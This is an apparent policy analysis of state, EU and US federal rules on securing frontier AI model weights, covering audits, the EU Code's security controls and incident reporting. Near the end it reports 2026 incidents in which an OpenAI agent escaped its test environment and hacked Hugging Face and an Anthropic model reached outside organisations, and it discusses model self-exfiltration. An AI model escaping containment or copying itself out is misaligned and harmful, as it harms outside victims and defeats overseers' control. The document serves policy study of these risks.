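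The department could also send AI developers non-binding letters about good security practice. It often tells banks how it expects them to apply its cybersecurity rule, without formally changing the rule. Insurance Journal noted that the department's 2024 guidance on AI added no new requirements. In May 2026 the department sent financial companies two more letters, this time about frontier models that make it faster and easier to find and exploit software flaws (Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* (2026)). If an AI developer publicly adopted the department's advice in its framework, it would then have to follow it.

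### Illinois adds an auditor

In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited an Illinois bill as evidence that members of both parties wanted outside auditors to check developers' promises. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes such a check.

The Illinois House had passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (MeriTalk, 2026). Pritzker signed it in Chicago, surrounded by lawmakers and advocates (Dougherty, 2026). The margins suggest that the bill met little of the resistance that had changed New York's. They don't show who did most to get it passed, or which developers wanted it rather than just choosing not to oppose it.

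The Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, and to comply with that framework. It does not require developers to adopt any particular safeguards, or even reasonable ones. One of the ten subjects is the security of unreleased weights, in the same words as the California and New York laws. The definition of a large developer, the right to redact and the injury test for reporting stolen weights also follow those two laws. The reporting deadline and the fines match New York's.

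The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring an audit. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance with the act's section on frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and make the auditor read the documents on its premises.

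Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and the auditor finds forty copies in the access logs that only one person approved. The audit report must describe and explain any material departure from the requirements, and recommend improvements where the auditor has any. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The Attorney General can then seek a fine for the broken promise. In California or New York, the same lapse might never be discovered unless an employee reported it.

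Suppose that another company promises only "appropriate access controls", and its logs show hundreds of people copying weights freely. The auditor has little to compare the logs with, because the act requires an audit of whether the developer kept its promises, not whether its security is good. A perceptive auditor might still criticise the company in the required assessment of its internal controls. Even so, the audit gives developers one more reason to keep their promises vague.

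The state may also learn less than the auditor. The act lets officials request the audit report, but the developer may make the same redactions in it as in public documents. A developer could therefore black out a finding about a weakness in its network as a cybersecurity secret. There is good reason to keep that finding from the public, but much less to keep it from the Attorney General.

An auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the "safety of frontier models", but the act doesn't mention expertise in computer or physical security. This omission is another concern because a specialist in dangerous model behaviour may know very little about insider threats or server rooms. A conscientious developer would hire both kinds of expert, and the act's general demand for "demonstrated competence" arguably requires it.

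Even with these gaps, the audit gives Illinois the strongest verification of the three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), describes it as a significant step beyond the other laws. The audit will also almost certainly require some additional spending, because the auditors must be paid. The more valuable spending would come before the audit, if managers fixed weaknesses to keep them out of the report.

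Illinois legislators tried to protect the audit requirement from a weaker federal rule. A developer may comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York's version of this option covers only incident reports. Illinois's conditions mention incident reporting, audits and catastrophic risk, but not the security of model weights. A federal regime that neglected weight security might therefore qualify, unless the state decided that equivalent mitigation of catastrophic risk had to include it.

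### Three similar laws

Lawyers disagree about how to describe the three state laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for the security of weights, because a company can write one framework for all three states if it writes to New York's level of detail and prepares for an audit under Illinois law. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so few developers could afford to avoid them.

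A stricter provision in one state can therefore also have effects in the others. A developer is unlikely to keep separate access rules for Illinois and California, and anyone in California can read an audit summary published for Illinois. If New York's office demands more detail, any resulting promises could become enforceable in all three states, because each state requires a developer to follow the framework it has written.

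John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the laws published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, defends their common approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against listing controls in a statute.

The objection that standards go out of date is weaker against the one New York repealed, because "reasonable" protections change with the technology and the original act required developers to take account of new capabilities and best practices every year. Hochul had made the opposite objection, that the text was not specific enough. Both objections are fair, but together they would rule out almost any minimum standard, since a specific one goes out of date and a flexible one is vague. In other fields, legislators set a general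 duty and let an expert agency fill in and update the details. New York never had both at the same time, since it had only the duty in 2025 and only the agency in 2026.

### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul announced the New York office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law was due to start. The next day the radio station WRFA reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) that developers would have to register and follow the state's guidelines from November. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, according to EconoTimes, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

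These steps matter because the office will receive the reports and can write the rules, but the Attorney General must bring most of the cases. The act tells the office to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General but doesn't require it to share them. An office with a handful of staff could easily spend its first year on registration and invoices, especially if a federal law may override the state's.

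Law firms are already advising developers on the act. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests building systems that detect unauthorised access to weights, and procedures for telling an ordinary bug from a reportable incident within 72 hours. It also suggests that developers consider asking the office to accept less frequent summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which the act otherwise requires every three months. The detection systems could lead to real security spending, at least at a company that doesn't already monitor its weights, while less frequent summaries would only reduce paperwork.

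The Illinois law's requirements take effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the Emergency Management Agency and pay a share of its costs. The reporting and whistleblower provisions begin on the same day. The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. Until then, the law's clause on model weights will have no effect, and auditors will have time to work out what to look for.

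The states could also help each other by sharing reports. In September 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposed sharing confidential reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York's act lets its office send incident reports to other government bodies and exempts the shared copies from the state's public records law. Shared reports would help Illinois in particular, because its emergency agency has no specialist AI office like the one New York is building. But the platform could carry only what developers have to report, which for now excludes a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

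## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has a minimum security standard for the most capable AI models, something campaigners in California and New York lost. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to give these models "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, translates this requirement into 25 controls. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules. It may open its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, within weeks.

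### A vague duty and a detailed code

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty applies regardless of a company's revenue or where it is based, as long as it offers the model in Europe.

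The experts who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* summarises Article 55's four main requirements. A developer must evaluate its model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate" protection. For most products, European standards bodies would define such a term in technical standards, but CSIS explains that AI safety was too new a field, and the deadline too close, for that slow process. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice as a stopgap,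 which companies, academics and civil society helped draft.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out. According to the European Commission, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They do not get immunity, and CSIS notes that only a formal European standard can create a legal presumption of compliance.

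The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, so breaking the Code is not itself an offence. But a signatory that ignored the Code would have to explain why its security was adequate despite falling short of measures it had accepted. In practice the EU has both a general duty in the statute and experts to supply the detail, which New York never had at the same time.

### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the others were small companies without a model powerful enough for the safety and security chapter to apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter and complained that other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules, would damage innovation. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

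Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any covered model it offers in Europe, but it must use its own evidence to persuade the Commission of what counts as adequate security.

Security was probably not the main reason xAI and Meta refused to sign the full Code. xAI accepted the security chapter and rejected the rest. Meta had built its reputation in AI on publishing model weights, and under the Code, a developer's security duties end once it publishes the weights.

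### Choosing which attackers to stop

The security rules are in Commitment 6. Signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". They must first define a Security Goal (Measure 6.1), then put in place the controls that meet it (Measure 6.2).

A Security Goal specifies which attackers a developer's security should stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) observes that the appropriate security measures depend on this goal, so a developer free to set its own goal could also choose how much security to provide. That would be little better than California's SB 53, under which the developer writes its own plan.

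Two definitions in the Code's glossary narrow this choice. Measure 6.1 requires a goal "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so a developer can't leave any of these out. It defines non-state external threats as attackers about as capable as ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target.

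That description follows RAND's definition of the outside attackers that SL3 should stop almost word for word. The insiders come from the same RAND category, but the Code also includes an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. A signatory therefore has to aim for something close to SL3, though the Code never uses the term.

The phrase "other expected threat actors" is harder to interpret. After years of official warnings, a leading developer could hardly deny expecting foreign intelligence services. On a strict reading, every leading developer that signed the code must therefore plan to stop these services, including the most capable, which RAND thought in 2024 were impossible to stop. Anthropic, a signatory, has admitted that its safeguards don't cover all such attackers.

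The Commission is unlikely to demand the impossible, and the text gives developers a good defence because it requires only "adequate" protection and an acceptable level of remaining risk, and lets developers write the criteria for what is acceptable. In practice, a developer probably has to take a position on state attackers and justify it to a regulator.

### The 25 controls

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to put in place the controls in Appendix 4 of the Code, along with anything else they need to meet the Security Goal. The appendix has five parts. The official text uses the word "parameters" for weights.

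| Part | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Strict identity and access rules | Staff log in with a second proof of identity and don't share accounts; being inside the office network is not enough to gain access |
| | Email filtering | Catches messages that trick staff into opening malicious files or giving away passwords |
| | Rules for removable media | Limit the use of USB sticks, which can carry malicious software |
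| | Regular software updates | Close known flaws before attackers exploit them |
| 4.2 Stored and running weights | Register of every copy | Tells the company which devices and places it has to guard |
| | Access controls with copying alerts | Warn the company when someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage |
| | Encryption in storage and transit | Makes a stolen disk useless without the key, which is held in a special security chip |
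| | Decryption only in temporary memory | Leaves no readable copy behind when the machine is switched off |
| | Confidential computing | Uses special hardware to shield the weights even while the model is running |
| | Guarded and inspected data centres | Keep out people without a reason to be there, and find planted devices |
| 4.3 Access through software | Approved list of people and programs | Removes unnecessary access; the company checks it at least every six months |
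| | Security review of software | Looks for flaws in any program that can reach the weights |
| | Limits on output | Make it slow and conspicuous to send out a very large file |
| | Few people with direct access | Leaves fewer employees for a spy to bribe or impersonate |
| 4.4 Insiders | Background checks | Screen employees and contractors who could reach the weights |
| | Staff training | Teaches people to recognise and report a disloyal colleague |
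| | Sandboxes | Keep a model in an isolated environment so that it can't copy itself out |
| | Checks on training data | Look for signs that a saboteur has tampered with it |
| 4.5 Assurance | Outside security reviews | Bring in independent experts to judge whether the defences work |
| | Red-teaming | Has specialists attack the company as a real intruder would |
| | Bug bounties | Pay members of the public who find flaws in public-facing systems |
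| | Integrity tests of staff | Check whether trusted people follow the rules when they have a chance to break them |
| | Secure reporting channel | Lets outsiders report a weakness safely |
| | Intrusion detection | Watches every device and network for suspicious activity |
| | Response team | Investigates alerts, stops attacks and repairs the damage |

Any competent company does much of what is in part 4.1. The expensive items are in parts 4.2 and 4.3, which may require a developer to change its training hardware and how its researchers work.

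A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code suggests keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. A company with huge data centres could reasonably use separate machines designed to hold keys instead, but it would have to explain the substitution to the Commission. Replacing background checks with managers' assurances that they know their teams well would not achieve the same objective.

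Confidential computing, red-teaming, bug bounties and outside reviews apply only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose, which is stricter than ordinary usage. But a developer can meet that definition by following "best practice", which the glossary defines as what developers of these models accept. That standard is weak if the whole industry is careless, and SB 1047's comparison with other developers had the same weakness.

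### Early versions and weaker models

Measure 6.2 lets developers add security controls in stages as a model's capabilities grow, because a half-trained model is less dangerous than a finished one. This saves money on early experiments but is risky, because a company can't easily re-equip a data centre in the middle of a training run. A developer that waits until the model is dangerous could install its best controls too late.

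Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than one available for free. Each time a stronger open-weight model is released, some older commercial models become exempt from the security rules without any amendment to the Code.

"Less capable" is hard to apply when one model is worse than another at most tasks but better at designing viruses. The Code doesn't say how to compare such models, but it tells readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. A developer would therefore have a weak case for leaving the virus-designing model unguarded on the basis of average test scores.

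The word "unreleased" in the American state laws leaves unclear whether a model is still covered once it is offered commercially. Under the Code, protection lasts until the weights are available for download or the developer has securely deleted them, so a commercial model stays covered while its weights remain private.

### What the Commission gets to see

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. In the security section, the signatory must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure and explain how the measures meet the goal. It must also explain how far the measures align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example, so RAND's scale remains in the Code as a point of comparison.

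Signatories to the Code give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. They publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so officials can see the details of a company's defences without those details reaching attackers. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives the state's Attorney General no express right to an unredacted plan.

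The exception for national security, however, could mean that the AI Office learns least about the most serious attackers. American developers have hired former intelligence officers and work with the US government. If American law classified what these developers know about defending against foreign states, they could lawfully withhold it from the AI Office.

The timing of reports also leaves gaps. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version that justifies the decision to proceed and describes changes in the wider risks. The interim version doesn't have to include the section on security measures. Developers then generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Only a market launch triggers a Model Report, so a company never has to write one for a model it keeps for its own use.

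Signatories must include any reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but the Code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer with a hundred security engineers can easily argue that its expertise is adequate, so Illinois's compulsory yearly audit is the stronger rule. However, an Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while a reviewer under the Code would check whether the company's defences can stop the attackers in its Security Goal.

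The Code also requires top management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risks, in amounts appropriate to those risks. The Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, one executive supports and monitors this work without also running research or product development, but a company may choose another structure. The rule on resources comes closer than anything in the American state laws to ordering a company to spend money on security. But it specifies no amount, and the Commission would find it very hard to prove that a budget was too small unless something had already gone wrong.

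### Reporting a theft within five days

A signatory must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The Code expressly includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", in which someone, or the model itself, takes the weights out of secure storage without permission.

A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights must submit its first report within five days. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after that. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would not have to report the same theft unless someone died or was injured.

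The Code is most naturally read as requiring signatories to report the theft of a model, even if the theft causes no further harm. It gives cybersecurity breaches their own reporting deadline, separate from those for deaths and property damage, which would be almost pointless if a breach counted only when it caused one of those harms. A developer's one argument for staying silent in Europe would be that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the Code accepts that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, so a theft with no such consequences might not count. It is less certain that the Commission could fine a company for not reporting, since the fine would have to be based on the Act.

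### How the drafts changed

The Code went through four versions. The European Commission announced the first in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In that draft, a single measure covered both safety and security. Developers were to link their protections to indicators of each risk, but the draft did not set a level of security.

Commenters asked for something more concrete. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks later, gave security its own commitment and set RAND's SL3 as the benchmark. The drafters wrote that they expected feedback on this choice. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the benchmark an explicit minimum, under which signatories would "meet at least the RAND SL3 security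 goal or equivalent". The final text of July 2025 doesn't mention SL3.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | "In line with" SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | A described attacker that closely matches SL3's |
| State attackers | SL4 encouraged if the developer expects them | SL4 required if the developer foresees them | Goal must include any "expected" attacker |
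| Listed controls | Required | Examples of how to reach SL3 | Required, unless the developer substitutes an equivalent |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited reviewer | One of the examples | Only if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Training methods and data | Unreleased methods protected alongside weights | Methods, data and code protected alongside weights | No longer named in the security commitment |
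| Models weaker than an open one | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

The final text is weaker than the third draft in one respect and stricter in another. In March the drafters set a target and let developers choose how to meet it, because commenters had called the earlier list of controls too prescriptive. In July they removed the target's name but made the list the default again. For a company that wants to do as little as possible, a default list is more burdensome than a level it can claim to have reached by its own methods.

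The final code did lose some protections, though. The drafts would have directly protected algorithmic methods, which can be worth as much to a rival as the weights. The final list's general controls still help by keeping intruders out of the network, but none is specifically for training methods. The final code also dropped the second draft's numerical targets. One target was for 100% of all copies of the weights to have the required protections, which a regulator could have checked fairly easily.

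The drafters explained their changes in notes to the second and third drafts but not in the final text, so their reasons for dropping SL3 must partly be inferred. Their closing statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One constraint is that the Act requires measures in proportion to the risk, which is hard to reconcile with a single security level for every covered model. The drafters may also have been reluctant to base a European legal duty on an American research organisation's document, especially as RAND had not offered its lists as a compliance regime.

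Dropping the name "SL3" makes a breach harder to prove. Under the third draft, an outside assessment that placed a developer below SL3 would have been direct evidence of a breach. Under the final Code, an official would first have to show that "below SL3" means unable to stop ten professionals with €1 million. That should be possible, given where the definition came from, but it gives a company's lawyers another point to dispute.

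### What companies and campaigners asked for

About 1,000 people and organisations joined the first plenary meeting in September 2024. Academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of them, and model developers only 4%. But the developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis, suspected that the real negotiation would happen there, and predicted that the drafters would take developers' comments very seriously because developers would have to carry out the rules.

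*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper made public through the German parliament's lobbying register, called the draft too complex and inflexible. It asked for outside assessments of models and reports of near misses to be voluntary. It also opposed a requirement to send the AI Office an early assessment of each model, usually before training was finished, arguing that this assessment would be premature and misleading.

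The results were mixed. The final Code still requires outside evaluators for most new models, unless the developer searches for a qualified one and can't find any. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, but a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report, and reports on actual incidents must include any related data on near misses. The final Code dropped the early assessment, which was a loss for security because the draft had told developers to consider whether their security was appropriate for the model they were about to create.

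The paper suggested merging the security commitment with others to shorten the text, but it did not object to SL3. Other companies may have objected to it in private workshops or in the hundreds of written submissions. Still, the paper gives a reason to doubt that industry lobbying removed the benchmark.

Charitable money helped shape the discussion in less direct ways. METR, the nonprofit that counted the companies' safety policies, wrote a template for the kind of framework the Code requires that sets protection at SL3 or above as the security standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body set up by the Nuffield Foundation, called the Code "a crucial mechanism" for spelling out developers' obligations. The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, runs the website where many people read the Act and the Code. RAND's scale was almost certainly the most valuable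 contribution to the security chapter, because it gave the drafters a ready-made description of the attacker.

The drafters came from a small circle. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired the working group on technical measures, including security. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of another group, later led the writing of California's expert report, and Marta Ziosi, also a vice-chair, co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's advice on SB 53. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for governance, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded. The AI Office selected its chairs partly for having no financial interests in the outcome, and nothing suggests that a donor dictated a clause. But because the circle was small, a donor who had funded research and expertise years earlier had a better chance of influencing the Code than one who paid for lobbyists in 2025.

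### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model and order a company to withdraw one from the market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Few of those models are likely to be worth stealing by then.

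The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. New York's maximum fine, for a repeated violation, is $3 million.

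A developer whose staff all share one administrator password could avoid liability in California by promising very little. In Europe, the first control on the list includes restrictions on account sharing, and the Commission could act before a theft occurred. It would have to show that the developer's protection as a whole was inadequate and that the company had been at least negligent. Even a tenth of the maximum fine would cost far more than fixing the problem.

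The Commission would first have to find out about the password, and this is the weak point because it learns about a company's security mainly from the company's own Model Report. Its power to evaluate models suits tests of what a model can do, but it is less clear that officials could use it to inspect a data centre or try to break into a network.

The security chapter's drafters warned in July 2025 that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They advised the Commission to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with headhunters, higher pay and quick decisions.

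### The first inquiries

The first test of these powers came from the escapes of summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin in October. Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

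On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. Officials had asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether any victims were based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

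The incidents are relevant to Commitment 6, which both companies accepted, even though nobody has alleged that anyone stole either company's weights. The commitment lists sandboxes around models as one of its controls against insiders. A model that can escape its sandbox and reach the internet has passed one of the barriers meant to stop it from copying itself.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October lawyers disputed the Commission's reach on this ground. Bloomberg's sources took the opposing view that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

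Both sides have some support in the Act. The exemption is broad and was meant to protect laboratories from product rules. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and under the Act's explanatory recitals, developers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that they never meant to test anything in the real world. That is probably true, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a company whose agent has hacked a real business.

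The answer matters more for model theft than for these incidents. Developers hold their newest and most valuable weights for weeks or months before launch, and the Code was written to cover that period. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before launch, the Commission could not fine a company for leaving an unreleased model unguarded, even if the company had signed the Code.

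## Proposals and executive action in Washington

No federal statute in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to protect its model weights. Federal law punishes people who steal trade secrets, and it gives companies a modest reason to be careful, because a company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. But no official checks those measures in advance, and a careless company risks losing its lawsuit rather than being fined. Since June the Trump administration has focused mostly on when developers may release their models. Several bills in Congress would do more. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to report any theft of weights within 72 hours.

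### Controls on release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and after Anthropic's forced withdrawal, other developers have good reason to treat voluntary requests as orders.

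Neither measure appears to require better security. Early access to a model lets officials learn what it can do, but little about who could steal it. The Office of Rep. Lieu, which announced a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, said the export order was a response to the models' hacking abilities. While customers were locked out, the weights presumably stayed on Anthropic's servers and remained just as attractive a target for theft.

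Governments can use export law to improve security. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights and set security conditions for storing them in foreign data centres. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A more promising measure is the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies (OpenAI,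 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Auditors and control standards could easily cover who can copy the weights. The standards due in January will determine whether they do. So far, the White House has described the auditors' job as monitoring model safety. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding". A company that ignored its auditor would owe no fine, though after June it might worry about what else the administration could do.

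### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called that pace fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

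The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), draws heavily on the state laws. A large developer would have to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that includes information on how it secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" improves on California's "unreleased" because it plainly covers a commercial model whose weights the company keeps private. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because a company must meet both tests, a rich laboratory with no product would still be exempt, as it is under SB 53.

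The bill's most valuable provision for security is its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised access to model weights, and their modification or theft, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights would have 72 hours to tell a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports. The three state laws would not require a report in that case, and the EU's code allows five days. The bill's reporting duty would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework.

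The Under Secretary would also receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer published with redactions, including any security section withheld from the public.

The fines are much larger than under the state laws because each day counts as a separate violation, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer that promised individual accounts in its framework and then let its staff share one administrator password for six months could owe about $180 million. It is unclear whether the same lapse could cost more than $1 million under California's act. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court to make the company comply.

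It is harder to tell whether the bill sets a minimum standard. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", covering each required subject, and would review them every year. A determined official could treat this as a power to require specific controls, perhaps RAND's list for SL3. A developer would answer that the requirements apply to a document, which need only contain "information" about how the company secures its weights. *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer's comparison of the main bills (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), supports the developer's reading, at least for the revised version published in November, which it describes as having no binding federal safety standards.

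An auditor would check each year whether a large developer had kept its promises, under terms very close to those of the Illinois law. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier could report that weak access controls left too much risk and recommend a remedy. It would have a motive to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately controlled and it had given no warning.

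The definition of "adequate" is a poor fit for security, though. Precautions count as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with weak security. A better test would compare the cost of stronger security with the risk it removes.

The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. After a full finding, the order could last 90 days and be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Federal bodies would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the administration could no longer use export law as it did in June, at least for that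 purpose. The power is less useful against theft, because a company that stops using a model still has the weights on its servers, and the summary does not list storage among the activities the Secretary may restrict.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July also brought containment into the debate. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such a clause could help protect both outsiders and model weights, since a model that can't leave its test environment can't copy its weights elsewhere.

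Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main December proposals with formal support from both parties. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

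Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

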